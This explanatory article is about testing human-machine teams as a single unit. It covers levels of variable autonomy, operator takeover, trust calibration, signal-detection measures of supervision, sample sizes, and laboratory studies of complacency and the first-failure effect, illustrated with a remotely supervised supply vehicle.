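# Testing Human-Machine Teams as One Unit and Validating the Limits of Variable Autonomy

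## Operator, machine and the limits of autonomy

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous systems working towards a single result. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines such teaming as a partnership that pursues a shared objective through interaction and communication. An operator is anyone who directs or supervises the machine, or who can take over from it, such as a pilot, a driver, a controller in an industrial plant or an office worker who has handed a task to an AI agent. Engineers can test the machine against its specification, and instructors can test the operator against a training standard, but the team can still fail when both pass because neither test covers the moments when one depends on the other.

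Suppose a ground vehicle carries supplies along ten kilometres of rough track between a depot and an outpost. An operator at the depot has its video feed, a steering console and a stop button. The operator can steer the vehicle by remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation. The vehicle can also drive itself while the operator watches the video and stops it when something looks wrong, or it can make the whole trip unwatched and report on arrival. Each arrangement is a level of autonomy, meaning a stated division of work and authority between operator and machine.

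### Levels of autonomy

Policy documents on AI often describe such arrangements by the operator's position relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system measures its situation and adjusts. An operator is in the loop when the machine needs approval to act. For example, the vehicle stops at a fallen branch, displays a way round it and waits. An operator is on the loop when the vehicle drives round the branch without asking, while the operator supervises and can stop it. An operator is out of the loop when the vehicle acts without approval or supervision.

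*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes the drawbacks of each arrangement. Approval at every step creates a bottleneck, and the person who approves may lack the information to judge. Supervision works only while the supervisor maintains situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. Leaving the operator out suits cases in which a person would react too slowly, such as an imminent car collision. But operators who are left out lose skill and awareness, so they are poorly prepared to step in when the automation fails. A single vehicle can combine these arrangements. For example, its emergency brake may act unprompted while the operator steers.

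*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024), a review of 42 papers, traces numbered scales of autonomy back to undersea robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people control submersibles and their manipulators from a distance. Their scale had ten levels, each requiring less human intervention than the one before. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) observed that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. They graded four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Under their model, the supply vehicle might find obstacles and compare routes without help but leave the choice of route to the operator. SAE J3016, the standard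 for road vehicles, has a simpler scale, from Level 0, at which a person drives, to Level 5, at which the automation drives under any condition. Researchers still dispute whether such scales are the right way to describe autonomy, since more autonomy in the machine need not mean less control or less work for the person.

### Variable autonomy and takeover

Most of these scales rested on the assumption that designers would fix the level of autonomy before the machine started work. Variable autonomy, as Reinmund and colleagues define it, is instead a way for people and robots to work together in which the robot's level changes during the job as circumstances change. Thirty of the 42 papers define the idea, but they use six names for it, including adjustable, adaptive and sliding autonomy, which only some researchers treat as synonyms. The motive is fairly constant. People cope better with complex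 and uncertain surroundings, and the machine reduces their workload and fatigue, so a team that can move work between the two should do better than one that cannot.

Sheridan and Verplank's older distinction between sharing and trading control helps define what counts as a change in the level of autonomy. A person and a computer share control when both are active at the same time, and trade it when one takes over from the other. An operator who steers while software nudges the vehicle away from a ditch is sharing control, so the level does not change. If the operator lets go and the vehicle drives on alone, they have traded control and the level has changed.

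Designers must decide who can start a change in the level of autonomy, and their choice affects testing. Under human initiative, only the operator can change the level. The vehicle may request a change, but the operator can refuse it, and timely changes depend on the operator noticing when one is due. Under system initiative, software changes the level, for instance when it predicts that the vehicle will fail at the next obstacle, and it may hand control to an operator who has been passive for an hour. Mixed initiative lets either side act, which requires each to have some information about the other's state and abilities. Designers can also settle the changes in advance by assigning a level to each stretch of the track. Reinmund and colleagues describe one such system, whose designers expected it to lower the operator's mental load but be less flexible. With three levels, there are six possible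 changes from one level to another. If either side can start each of them, a tester faces twelve cases before accounting for weather or terrain.

The change that matters most for safety is the takeover, in which the operator resumes control from the machine, whether or not the machine requested it. Methnani and colleagues warn designers of high-risk systems not to assume that a person will resume control immediately and without disruption, or respond to a request at all. Sometimes a takeover is physically impossible. For example, a rescue robot may have to switch from teleoperation to driving itself because its radio link has failed, and the same failure prevents the operator from correcting it.

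An autonomy boundary is the limit of the conditions under which a given level of autonomy has been shown to be acceptable with real operators. For supervised driving, the supply vehicle's boundary might be dry gravel, daylight, speeds below 20 kilometres an hour, a working video link, one vehicle per operator and no more than an hour at the screen. Half of these conditions concern the operator or what the operator can see. A vehicle whose radar works well in fog may still need a boundary that excludes fog, because a supervisor who sees only grey on the screen cannot supervise it. The boundary therefore differs from the machine's technical limits, and engineers cannot work it out from the machine's test results alone.

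### Trouble without a machine error

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) paired each of 24 students at Delft University of Technology with a software agent in a simple computer game. Each pair had to fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Neither partner could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in. The experimenters programmed the agent to make no mistakes, so that misplaced trust in a faulty partner could not explain the results. Every student played at four levels of agent autonomy, which ranged from commanding each small action, such as going to a room or picking up a block, to setting the agent to work on the whole task with one command.

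As autonomy rose, participants gave fewer commands and ranked the agent as less demanding to work with, but harder to follow and predict. At the highest level, the two players most often wasted effort by carrying blocks of the same colour, and the agent most often blocked the person's way into a room. Ten blocks went astray in the experiment, five at the highest level and three at the lowest, where heavy workload was the likely cause.

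The effect on speed is much less certain. Average completion times first improved and then worsened as autonomy increased, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). For 83 percent of participants, the fastest round was at a level below the highest, but with four levels chance alone would produce 75 percent. The experimenters also deliberately removed almost all communication, so the agent reported only that it had finished a task. The study is therefore evidence only against high autonomy combined with minimal communication. It does establish that a human and a machine can get in each other's way even when the machine does everything correctly, a problem that a test of the agent alone would have missed.

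### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers what happens to people whose job is to monitor an automatic system. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, took most of her material from industrial process plants and some from flight decks.

She starts with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. On the supply track, this means the vehicle drives itself over the easy gravel but the operator has to take it through the washed-out ford.

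The same division of labour deprives operators of the practice they need for hard cases. Bainbridge noted that an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions and no overshoot, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a year monitoring may be a beginner again when they have to take over. Something is also likely to have gone wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Operators also become slower to recall what they know, because people quickly retrieve only the knowledge they use often.

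Operators also need time to learn what a system is doing before they take control. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time and acts on very little information. The supply vehicle's operator is in this position when called to the screen as the front wheels enter the water.

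Bainbridge thought that operators could not solve the monitoring problem simply by watching more carefully. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where hardly anything happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm itself has failed, and operators do not monitor a system well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct, much as automatic steering could mask a tyre that is slowly losing air. And if management installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can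 only judge whether the results look acceptable.

She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. A short period of manual control in every shift would maintain operators' skills, and where that is impossible they need practice on a simulator. Neither prepares them for unforeseen faults, so she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies rather than set responses.

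*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument with no experiment of its own. It gives good reasons to expect that skill and attention will decline, but it doesn't show how fast or how far, or whether a particular design avoids the decline. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. For the same reason, an early trial staffed by veteran drivers could make the supply vehicle look safer than it will be with their successors.

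### Trust and reliance

Some operators take over from the machine rather than leave it alone. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. The operators may have distrusted the automation, been bored, or wanted to keep their skills in practice. Their behaviour alone does not show which, so researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is the operator's attitude that the machine will do what is needed in an uncertain situation. Reliance is how the operator acts, whether by accepting, checking, overriding or ignoring the machine's actions.

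Trust and reliance can easily differ. An operator watching three vehicles may leave one to drive itself while doubting that it can cope, and an operator who fully trusts a vehicle may still check every turn because the rules require it. The literature often blurs this distinction. Chen and colleagues describe trust in automation as an agent's reliability in uncertain conditions, which is a property of the machine rather than an attitude of the person. Reinmund and colleagues found that researchers had used the same measures, how often the autonomy level changed and how long the team spent at each level, to assess reliance, trust, efficiency or effectiveness of interaction. To interpret a finding that "trust increased", a reader needs to know what the experimenters recorded.

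Whether trust is too high or too low depends on the machine. Methnani and colleagues write that a supervisor who trusts the machine too much rarely intervenes, while one who trusts it too little intervenes too often. But rare intervention is appropriate if the vehicle rarely errs. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs in the current conditions, so a level of trust that is justified on dry gravel may be excessive on the same track after rain.

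Familiarity can push trust past that point without anyone being careless. Suppose the vehicle misjudges one obstacle in a hundred, independently each time. The chance that an operator sees it pass a hundred obstacles without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. That chance falls below 5 percent only after about 300 obstacles. An operator who concludes after a quiet first week in good weather that the vehicle does not make this kind of mistake has drawn a natural inference from too little evidence. Familiarity-driven excess trust is trust that grows with uneventful use beyond what the machine's performance warrants. It is hard to detect because the team's results look excellent until the first serious error.

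### What a test of the whole team must answer

The supply vehicle's testers need to know how well operator and vehicle perform together, whether that performance changes as the operator gets used to the vehicle, and where each level of autonomy stops being acceptable.

Assessing joint performance requires measuring both the result, such as loads delivered, collisions and time taken, and how the operator and machine worked together. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

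Measuring how operators change as they become familiar with a machine requires observing the same operators repeatedly and having errors for them to catch. A good machine makes few errors, so testers may introduce some on purpose, known as seeded failures. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. For the same reason, a tester who seeds too many failures will measure operators who are warier than any who will later do the job.

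To find where a level of autonomy stops being acceptable, testers must look for the conditions in which the team begins to fail, such as rain, fog, a weak communications link, a second vehicle or the end of a long shift. Research on variable autonomy offers limited help, because little of it took place under such conditions. Of the 28 experiments with human operators that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, half ran in virtual environments and most of the others in contrived settings such as indoor obstacle courses. The operators were often students and, in a few studies, the researchers themselves.

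## Measuring the team's performance and the operator's trust

### Baselines for the team's result

Suppose an operator and the supply vehicle together deliver 93 of every 100 loads on time and undamaged. Whether that is a good result depends on what each could do alone. If the operator delivers 90 by driving the vehicle remotely, the automation has helped. But if the vehicle delivers 95 unsupervised, the operator has made things worse, and testers who compared the team only with the operator would not notice. They need to compare the team with both the operator alone and the vehicle alone.

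The claim being tested determines which comparison matters most. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines meaningful human oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions. By that definition, the team has to outperform the machine alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. In handover, a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and trusts right ones well enough that the team outperforms either the person or the machine alone. A team that falls short of synergy may still be worth having, for instance if the operator delays a few loads but prevents a rare collision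 with a pedestrian.

Averages can hide how much better a team could do. Suppose 80 of the 100 trips are on a dry track and 20 on a wet one. The vehicle alone delivers 99 percent of its loads in the dry and 79 percent in the wet, or 95 loads overall. The operator alone delivers 91 percent in the dry and 86 percent in the wet, or 90 overall. A team that left every dry trip to the vehicle and every wet trip to the operator would deliver about 96, so a team that delivers 93 is not making full use of the abilities it already has.

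This comparison is fair only if every arrangement faces the same mix of conditions. Running the vehicle unsupervised may be too dangerous outside a simulator or a closed track. Testers can instead record the path the vehicle had planned when the operator intervened, then replay it to judge whether the vehicle would have collided with something.

### How the team reached its result

Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its individual members. They wrote this briefing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation that works for the US government. Their framework sorts measures into capability, interaction and performance. Capability is what the team brings to the test, such as the operator's training and the vehicle's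 sensors. Interaction covers how the members share information, divide their attention and intervene in each other's work. Performance is the outcome, including whether the team completed the task, how long it took and how good its decisions were.

Wojton and colleagues also warn that evaluators cannot identify a team's vulnerabilities from mission outcomes alone. Twenty undamaged deliveries may include five in which the operator pressed the stop button a metre from a ditch. Counting interventions is not enough either. The briefing cites research in which performance follows an inverted U as intervention increases, because some intervention corrects errors but too much disrupts the work.

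The framework lists what to measure, but testers must still choose instruments and pass marks. When an operator supervises a machine, the most useful process measures are situation awareness, workload, and how quickly and how well the operator takes over.

The engineer Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests an operator's situation awareness in a simulator. The tester freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks where the vehicle is, whether it is slowing because of an obstacle or a weak radio link, and whether it will reach the ford before dark. The tester then checks the answers against the simulator's record.

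SAGAT measures knowledge directly, without relying on operators' opinions of their own awareness. But it interrupts the task, and operators can learn from the questions what to look for next time. On a live track nobody can freeze the vehicle's surroundings, so a tester might ask a question over the radio and time the answer, which adds to the operator's work. Correct answers also don't guarantee that an operator will act.

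Workload is the share of an operator's physical or mental resources that the task demands. Testers usually ask operators to rate it. The best-known instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the operator's view of their own performance. Validated single-question scales are easier to repeat during a run. A low score is not necessarily good, because an operator with almost nothing to do faces the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described.

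To measure takeover time, testers must decide when to start the clock. If the machine requests a takeover, the clock starts with the request. If the machine fails without warning, the clock should start when an attentive operator could first have seen the problem, and testers need to set that moment before the trial. The end point also matters, because an operator may grasp the controls several seconds before steering usefully.

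Takeover quality covers what happens after the operator responds: how far the vehicle strays from a safe path, how hard it brakes, how close it comes to an obstacle and whether the operator chose the right action. An operator who presses stop within a second while the vehicle is halfway across the ford reacts quickly but strands the load. The average takeover time can also mislead testers. If the vehicle reaches the water six seconds after requesting a takeover, they need to know how many takeovers took longer than that.

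### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Trust is an attitude, so testers have to infer it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews about thirty ways to do this and groups them into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals.

Researchers most often measure trust by asking people how much they trust the system. Kohn and colleagues found that scales written by the experimenters were more common than any other measure, and that most had only one question. This makes results hard to compare between studies. The most widely used published scale, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has twelve items, some about trust and some about distrust. Later research found that it was less sensitive than other scales and biased towards positive answers.

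In *Developing AI Trust*, a guide for defence testers, Razin and Alexander (2024) count more than 60 trust surveys of widely varying quality. A scale that measures trust as one quantity can show whether an operator trusts the system, while one that measures several components separately can help explain why. Short surveys suit repeated use during a task. Longer ones provide more information but should be given before and after it. Too many questions in either kind of survey tire people and worsen their answers.

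Questionnaires can also separate trust in the machine from confidence in oneself. Kohn and colleagues describe two questions based on the idea that operators rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. The distinction matters for the supply vehicle's operator, who may intervene less after six months because their driving has deteriorated, even if their trust in the vehicle has not changed.

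The main weakness of questionnaires is timing. Asking during a task interrupts it, and asking afterwards makes the answer depend on memory. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* adds that knowing the outcome can distort ratings given after a task. People's answers also do not always match their behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes several experiments in which reported trust did not match use of an aid, including one in which participants answered comprehension questions with help from a conversational bot.

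Operators' behaviour is easier to record continuously than their stated trust, because a log can capture every time they accepted, checked or overrode the vehicle's choice without interrupting them. Testers should distinguish between following a warning and not intervening when there is no warning. An operator who brakes at every warning may also assume the track is clear when none sounds, so a trial needs both false warnings and hazards that trigger no warning.

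Checking needs to carry a realistic penalty. If the operator can inspect another camera view instantly and without penalty, experimenters can learn little about trust from frequent checks. Some experimenters therefore impose a penalty, such as 30 seconds of lost time per check.

Observers cannot tell from behaviour alone why an operator relies on a machine. Kohn and colleagues note that busy operators may accept a machine's output because they have no capacity to check it, while operators with too little to do may check more. People also rely more on themselves when the risk is high. If reliance rises on the day the operator receives a second vehicle, workload is a more likely cause than increased trust.

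Physiological signals can measure trust continuously without asking the operator questions, and eye tracking has the best support among them. Operators who trust a machine less tend to look more often at the part of the display where it works, and Kohn and colleagues recommend recording these glances alongside behaviour. The method works best when the machine's task has its own area on the screen. Even then, knowing where the operator looked does not establish that they took anything in.

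Skin conductance and heart rate respond to stress and mental effort as well as to trust. Kohn and colleagues advise against using either as a main measure until it has been validated further. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, can detect surprise when automation makes an error, but its use for measuring trust remains exploratory. According to *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, earlier models of trust based on bodily signals came from settings in which the operator was in the loop. Those models may not suit tests of supervised machines, because someone who approves each action may show different patterns from someone who watches for an hour and rarely intervenes.

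Since each kind of measure misses something, Razin and Alexander recommend combining them. In 2022 Krausman and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a toolkit that combines questionnaires with measures of communication, physiology, behaviour and facial expression. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting software. The software's first version offers about 40 self-report options and analyses who talks to whom. In one example with simulated data, a single crew member accounted for 92 percent of the messages on the command network over 23 seconds. Such a burst could reflect trust, a heavy workload or the crew member's job, so testers would need other measures to interpret it.

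The HAT3 display colours high reported trust green and low trust red, so a crew that trusted the machine more than its abilities justified would appear in green. Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have to change the colours when they add recommendations for intervening, so that green means calibrated trust and red means trust that is too high or too low. The software would then also need data on how well the machine performs in the current conditions.

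### Supervision as signal detection

Evaluators can use signal detection theory to judge an operator's reliance against the machine's performance. Psychologists use the theory to study how well people distinguish a signal from background noise. For an operator supervising a machine, the signal is a machine error, which the operator can catch or miss. The operator can also leave a correct output alone or override it by mistake. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply this approach to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

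The theory separates two quantities that a count of interventions combines. *Sensitivity* (d′) is how well the operator can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the *response criterion* is how much evidence the operator requires before stepping in. An operator can intervene less often because they notice less, because they require stronger evidence, or for both reasons. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses both quantities to model people who work with an automatic classifier, with a separate sensitivity for the person and for the machine.

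Three rates are enough to calculate the team's error rate. Let *e* be the proportion of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *d* the proportion of those errors that the operator catches, and *f* the proportion of correct outputs that the operator wrongly overrides. Assume that the operator successfully corrects every error they catch and that every wrongful override produces an error. Then:

team error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

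The first term is the rate of machine errors that the operator misses, and the second is the rate of errors that the operator adds. Suppose the supply vehicle makes the wrong choice at 5 percent of obstacles. In the first weeks, its operators catch 80 percent of these errors and wrongly override 1 percent of correct choices. The team's error rate is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195, or 1.95 percent, well below the vehicle's 5 percent.

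After months of use, the operators catch only 30 percent of the errors and wrongly override 0.2 percent of correct choices. The team's error rate is now 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0369, or 3.69 percent. It has almost doubled, although the vehicle has not changed. These rates are invented, but they show how a decline in supervision could escape notice.

| Per 1,000 obstacles | First weeks | After months |
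|---|---:|---:|
| Vehicle errors | 50 | 50 |
| Errors the operators catch | 40 | 15 |
| Errors the operators miss | 10 | 35 |
| Correct choices they wrongly override | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Team errors | 19.5 | 36.9 |
| Share of vehicle choices they accept | 95% | 98% |
| Share of overrides that are justified | 81% | 89% |

The last two rows show that the operators accept more of the vehicle's choices and are more often right when they intervene. A manager who looked only at those rows would see a smoother operation, and auditors who reviewed only the interventions would find an improvement. The 35 missed errors are among the choices that the operators accepted, so the auditors would also have to examine a sample of those.

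The formula also shows when supervision stops helping. The operator reduces the error rate only if the errors they remove, *ed*, outnumber the errors they add, (1 − *e*)*f*. With a machine error rate of 5 percent, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the rate of wrongful overrides. If engineers improve the vehicle until it errs at 0.5 percent of obstacles, the required ratio rises to 199. The operators from the first weeks, whose ratio is 80, reduce errors on the original vehicle but would raise the improved vehicle's error rate from 0.5 percent to about 1.1 percent.

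That conclusion depends on counting all errors equally. An unnecessary stop may delay the supply vehicle by two minutes, while a missed obstacle may break an axle, so testers should weight each term by the severity of the error it counts. The conclusion also assumes that operators correct every error they catch, which is optimistic. If they notice 80 percent of errors but act successfully on only 90 percent of those, the effective catch rate is 72 percent.

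### Why error rates do not simply multiply

A simpler calculation, which multiplies the machine's error rate by the person's, gives a much lower team error rate. If the machine errs 5 percent of the time and the person 10 percent, the result is 0.5 percent. The formula above gives the same number only if the operator catches 90 percent of the machine's errors and never overrides a correct output.

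There is little reason to expect either. The 10 percent usually comes from people who perform the task themselves, but the team's result depends on how often a supervisor misses the machine's errors. A person who steers around obstacles all day may fail at one in ten. Watching a vehicle avoid them correctly hundreds of times is a different task, and the vehicle's apparent confidence may influence what the supervisor sees.

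Multiplying the two error rates also assumes that the person's errors and the machine's errors are independent, but the same conditions can cause both to fail. Suppose one obstacle in ten is hard to see. The machine errs at 41 percent of the hard obstacles and 1 percent of the easy ones, which averages 5 percent. The person errs at 55 percent of the hard ones and 5 percent of the easy ones, which averages 10 percent. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both will fail at 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 2.3 percent of obstacles. Even without complacency, that is more than four times the 0.5 percent obtained by multiplying the averages.

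Testers therefore have to measure the catch rate with operators in the supervisory role, and do so separately for the conditions that matter.

### A test for familiarity-driven excess trust

Razin and Alexander advise that testing is not "one and done" and must allow enough time and interaction for trust to build. A single afternoon in the simulator measures only how people behave when they are new to the system.

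One possible design uses 60 operators and repeated sessions. Testers randomly assign 20 operators to encounter their first seeded failure after two hours of uneventful supervision, 20 after twenty hours and 20 after sixty. If fewer operators catch the failure in the groups with more exposure, familiarity is a likely cause. Giving all 60 a failure in every session would cost less, but it would remove the familiarity that the experiment is meant to study. After the first seeded failure, testers can add more to see how long the operator's resulting caution lasts.

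The seeded failures need to resemble the machine's natural errors and be equally difficult in every group. Testers can prepare several, such as a missed ditch, a misjudged water depth and a wrong turn, and rotate them among the groups. They should also check that forewarned operators can see each failure in time, because testers can't learn anything about trust from an operator's failure to notice something that wasn't visible. In a live trial, a second person with a stop button can prevent an accident, but operators who know about that person may rely on them.

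Throughout the trial, the testers should track reliance on correct and incorrect outputs separately. The overall acceptance rate cannot distinguish the two, because a good machine produces so many correct outputs that they dominate the average. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for a similar distinction in European AI law, with tests of whether people can use good algorithmic advice and ignore or correct bad advice.

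In the supply vehicle example, operators go from accepting 99 percent of correct choices to 99.8 percent, and from accepting 20 percent of wrong choices to 70 percent. They have become more willing to accept the vehicle's choices, right or wrong. If they had learned where the vehicle tends to fail, they would have accepted more of its correct choices and fewer of its wrong ones. This better discrimination would justify their greater trust on the dry gravel.

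A rise in both rates does not by itself prove that trust is excessive, because some of the decline in interventions may be a reasonable response to experience. An operator who learns that a machine is usually right should require stronger evidence before overriding it. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful and the machine is right 95 percent of the time, an override makes sense only when the operator's evidence is at least 19 times as likely if the machine is wrong as if it is right.

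Signal detection theory can estimate how well operators tell errors from correct choices, separately from how willing they are to intervene. Its basic version measures this ability as d′ = z(d) − z(f), where d is the catch rate, f is the wrongful override rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. In the first weeks, d′ is 0.84 − (−2.33), or about 3.2. After months it is −0.52 − (−2.88), or about 2.4. If the operators had only become more reluctant to intervene, they would still have caught about 61 percent of errors at a wrongful override rate of 0.2 percent, and the team's error rate would have risen only slightly, to about 2.1 percent. The catch rate fell to 30 percent, so the operators have also become worse at telling errors from correct choices, perhaps because they look at the screen less often.

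Testers can therefore suspect excess trust if the machine's performance stays the same but operators accept more of its errors as they use it more, and the team's error rate or cost rises as a result. Questionnaires and eye tracking help identify the cause. If reported trust has risen and operators look at the video less, excess trust is a plausible explanation. If reported trust has not changed but workload has increased, the operators may be overstretched.

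Two more comparisons can rule out other causes. At the end of the trial, testers can tell operators that one of the next ten obstacles will involve a failure. Operators who missed the surprise failure but catch the announced one still have the skill, so the problem lies in how they supervise. Testers can also have a separate group drive remotely for the same number of hours, then supervise briefly before its first failure, to check whether the passage of time or general tiredness would have produced the same decline.

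### How many operators a test needs

Each operator can encounter a first unexpected failure only once, so testers need a new operator for every observation when they measure how often people miss such a failure after a given amount of exposure.

Suppose that 20 operators encounter their first failure after sixty hours and all of them catch it. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be considerably higher. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent operators all catch the failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest miss rate that testers cannot reasonably exclude:

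upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 operators the bound is 13.9 percent, so even after a perfect result, operators could still miss about one failure in seven. To show that the miss rate is below 1 percent, testers need 299 operators with no misses, or 473 if one operator misses. These numbers apply to one type of failure, one set of conditions and one amount of exposure, so a test at three levels of exposure would require almost 900 operators even with no misses.

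Testing the same people repeatedly does not avoid the problem. Twenty operators who each face 15 failures produce 300 observations, but results from the same person tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 14 × 0.2, leaving the equivalent of 79 independent observations. Even with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is nearly 4 percent. Repeated testing also leads operators to expect failures, so the result no longer describes the unsuspecting operators the test was meant to measure.

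Detecting a large decline is much easier than proving that misses are rare. By the usual approximation, about 15 operators per group give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 30 percent at the 5 percent significance level. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent takes about 290 per group. The 60-operator design above could therefore detect a collapse in supervision but would probably miss a moderate decline.

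The less often the machine errs, the less precisely testers need to know the operators' miss rate. If the machine errs at 5 percent of obstacles, a miss rate of 13.9 percent would let through errors at 0.7 percent of obstacles. If it errs at 0.1 percent, the same miss rate would let through errors at only about 0.014 percent. For a very reliable machine, 20 operators might therefore be enough to support an acceptable limit on missed errors. But operators of such a machine also go much longer without seeing a failure, so those 20 people would have to supervise it for correspondingly longer before the test.

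## Laboratory experiments on trust that grows with use

Psychologists who study poor supervision distinguish complacency from automation bias. A complacent operator monitors a machine too little because they assume it is working. Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's recommendation without properly weighing other available information. It can lead to a commission error, in which the operator follows wrong advice. An operator who accepts a diagnosis without looking at the instruments shows both complacency and automation bias.

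Both can have causes other than familiarity, so an experiment on uneventful use has to vary only the amount of use.

### Steady reliability

In an early experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

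After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the reliability, so the failures were easy enough to see and people missed them only when other work competed for their attention. By that reasoning, the supply vehicle's operator is more likely to miss a failure while also steering a second vehicle than with nothing else to do, at least over a session this short.

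The experiment is only indirect evidence about uneventful use, because participants with constant reliability still met failures. They differed from the other participants in that their automation behaved the same way throughout. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later gave 120 non-pilots 30 or 60 minutes of training on the automation in a flight simulation, and again found that constantly high reliability increased complacency.

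Real systems usually fail far less often than the ones in these simulations. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, therefore ran two studies of how system reliability, task complexity, trust and experience with the system affect monitoring. People who trusted the system more monitored it less effectively. An earlier dissertation on the same subject, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), concluded that when systems are highly reliable, complex tasks and extensive experience "may severely impair" an operator's ability to notice unanticipated states. This pattern would be expected if familiarity led to excess trust. But a correlation between trust and poor monitoring does not show which causes the other, and a later experiment that varied exposure directly produced a less clear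 result.

### The first failure

That experiment built on earlier work on aid failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had participants supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants followed it. In a companion experiment from the same group, 75 percent did, so neither figure is a general rate. Most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked the readings that would have exposed the mistake. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training, were more likely to skip these checks.

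Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used the same kind of simulation to separate the effect of many correct diagnoses from that of a single wrong one. The 88 participants, engineering students who had practised on two earlier days, each supervised the atmosphere of a remote space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, an alarm sounded and a decision aid named the fault and proposed a repair, which it carried out if the participant agreed. Participants could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings on the screen. If they approved the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red and they had to stabilise the system by hand.

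The experimenters divided the students into four groups. The aid gave each group either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end of the session. Two of the groups also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. All the students expected five half-hour blocks, so they could not tell when the session was about to end. The table gives the number of students who followed the final wrong diagnosis.

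| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

People were about four times as likely to follow the aid's first wrong diagnosis as its second, which researchers call a first-failure effect. This matters for testing because an average over many failures hides the effect. If a tester gave each operator ten failures, and operators missed the first at a rate of 20.4 percent and each of the others at 4.5 percent, the average miss rate would be 6.1 percent. That average would be of little use for predicting whether an operator would miss a failure after an uneventful year with the supply vehicle.

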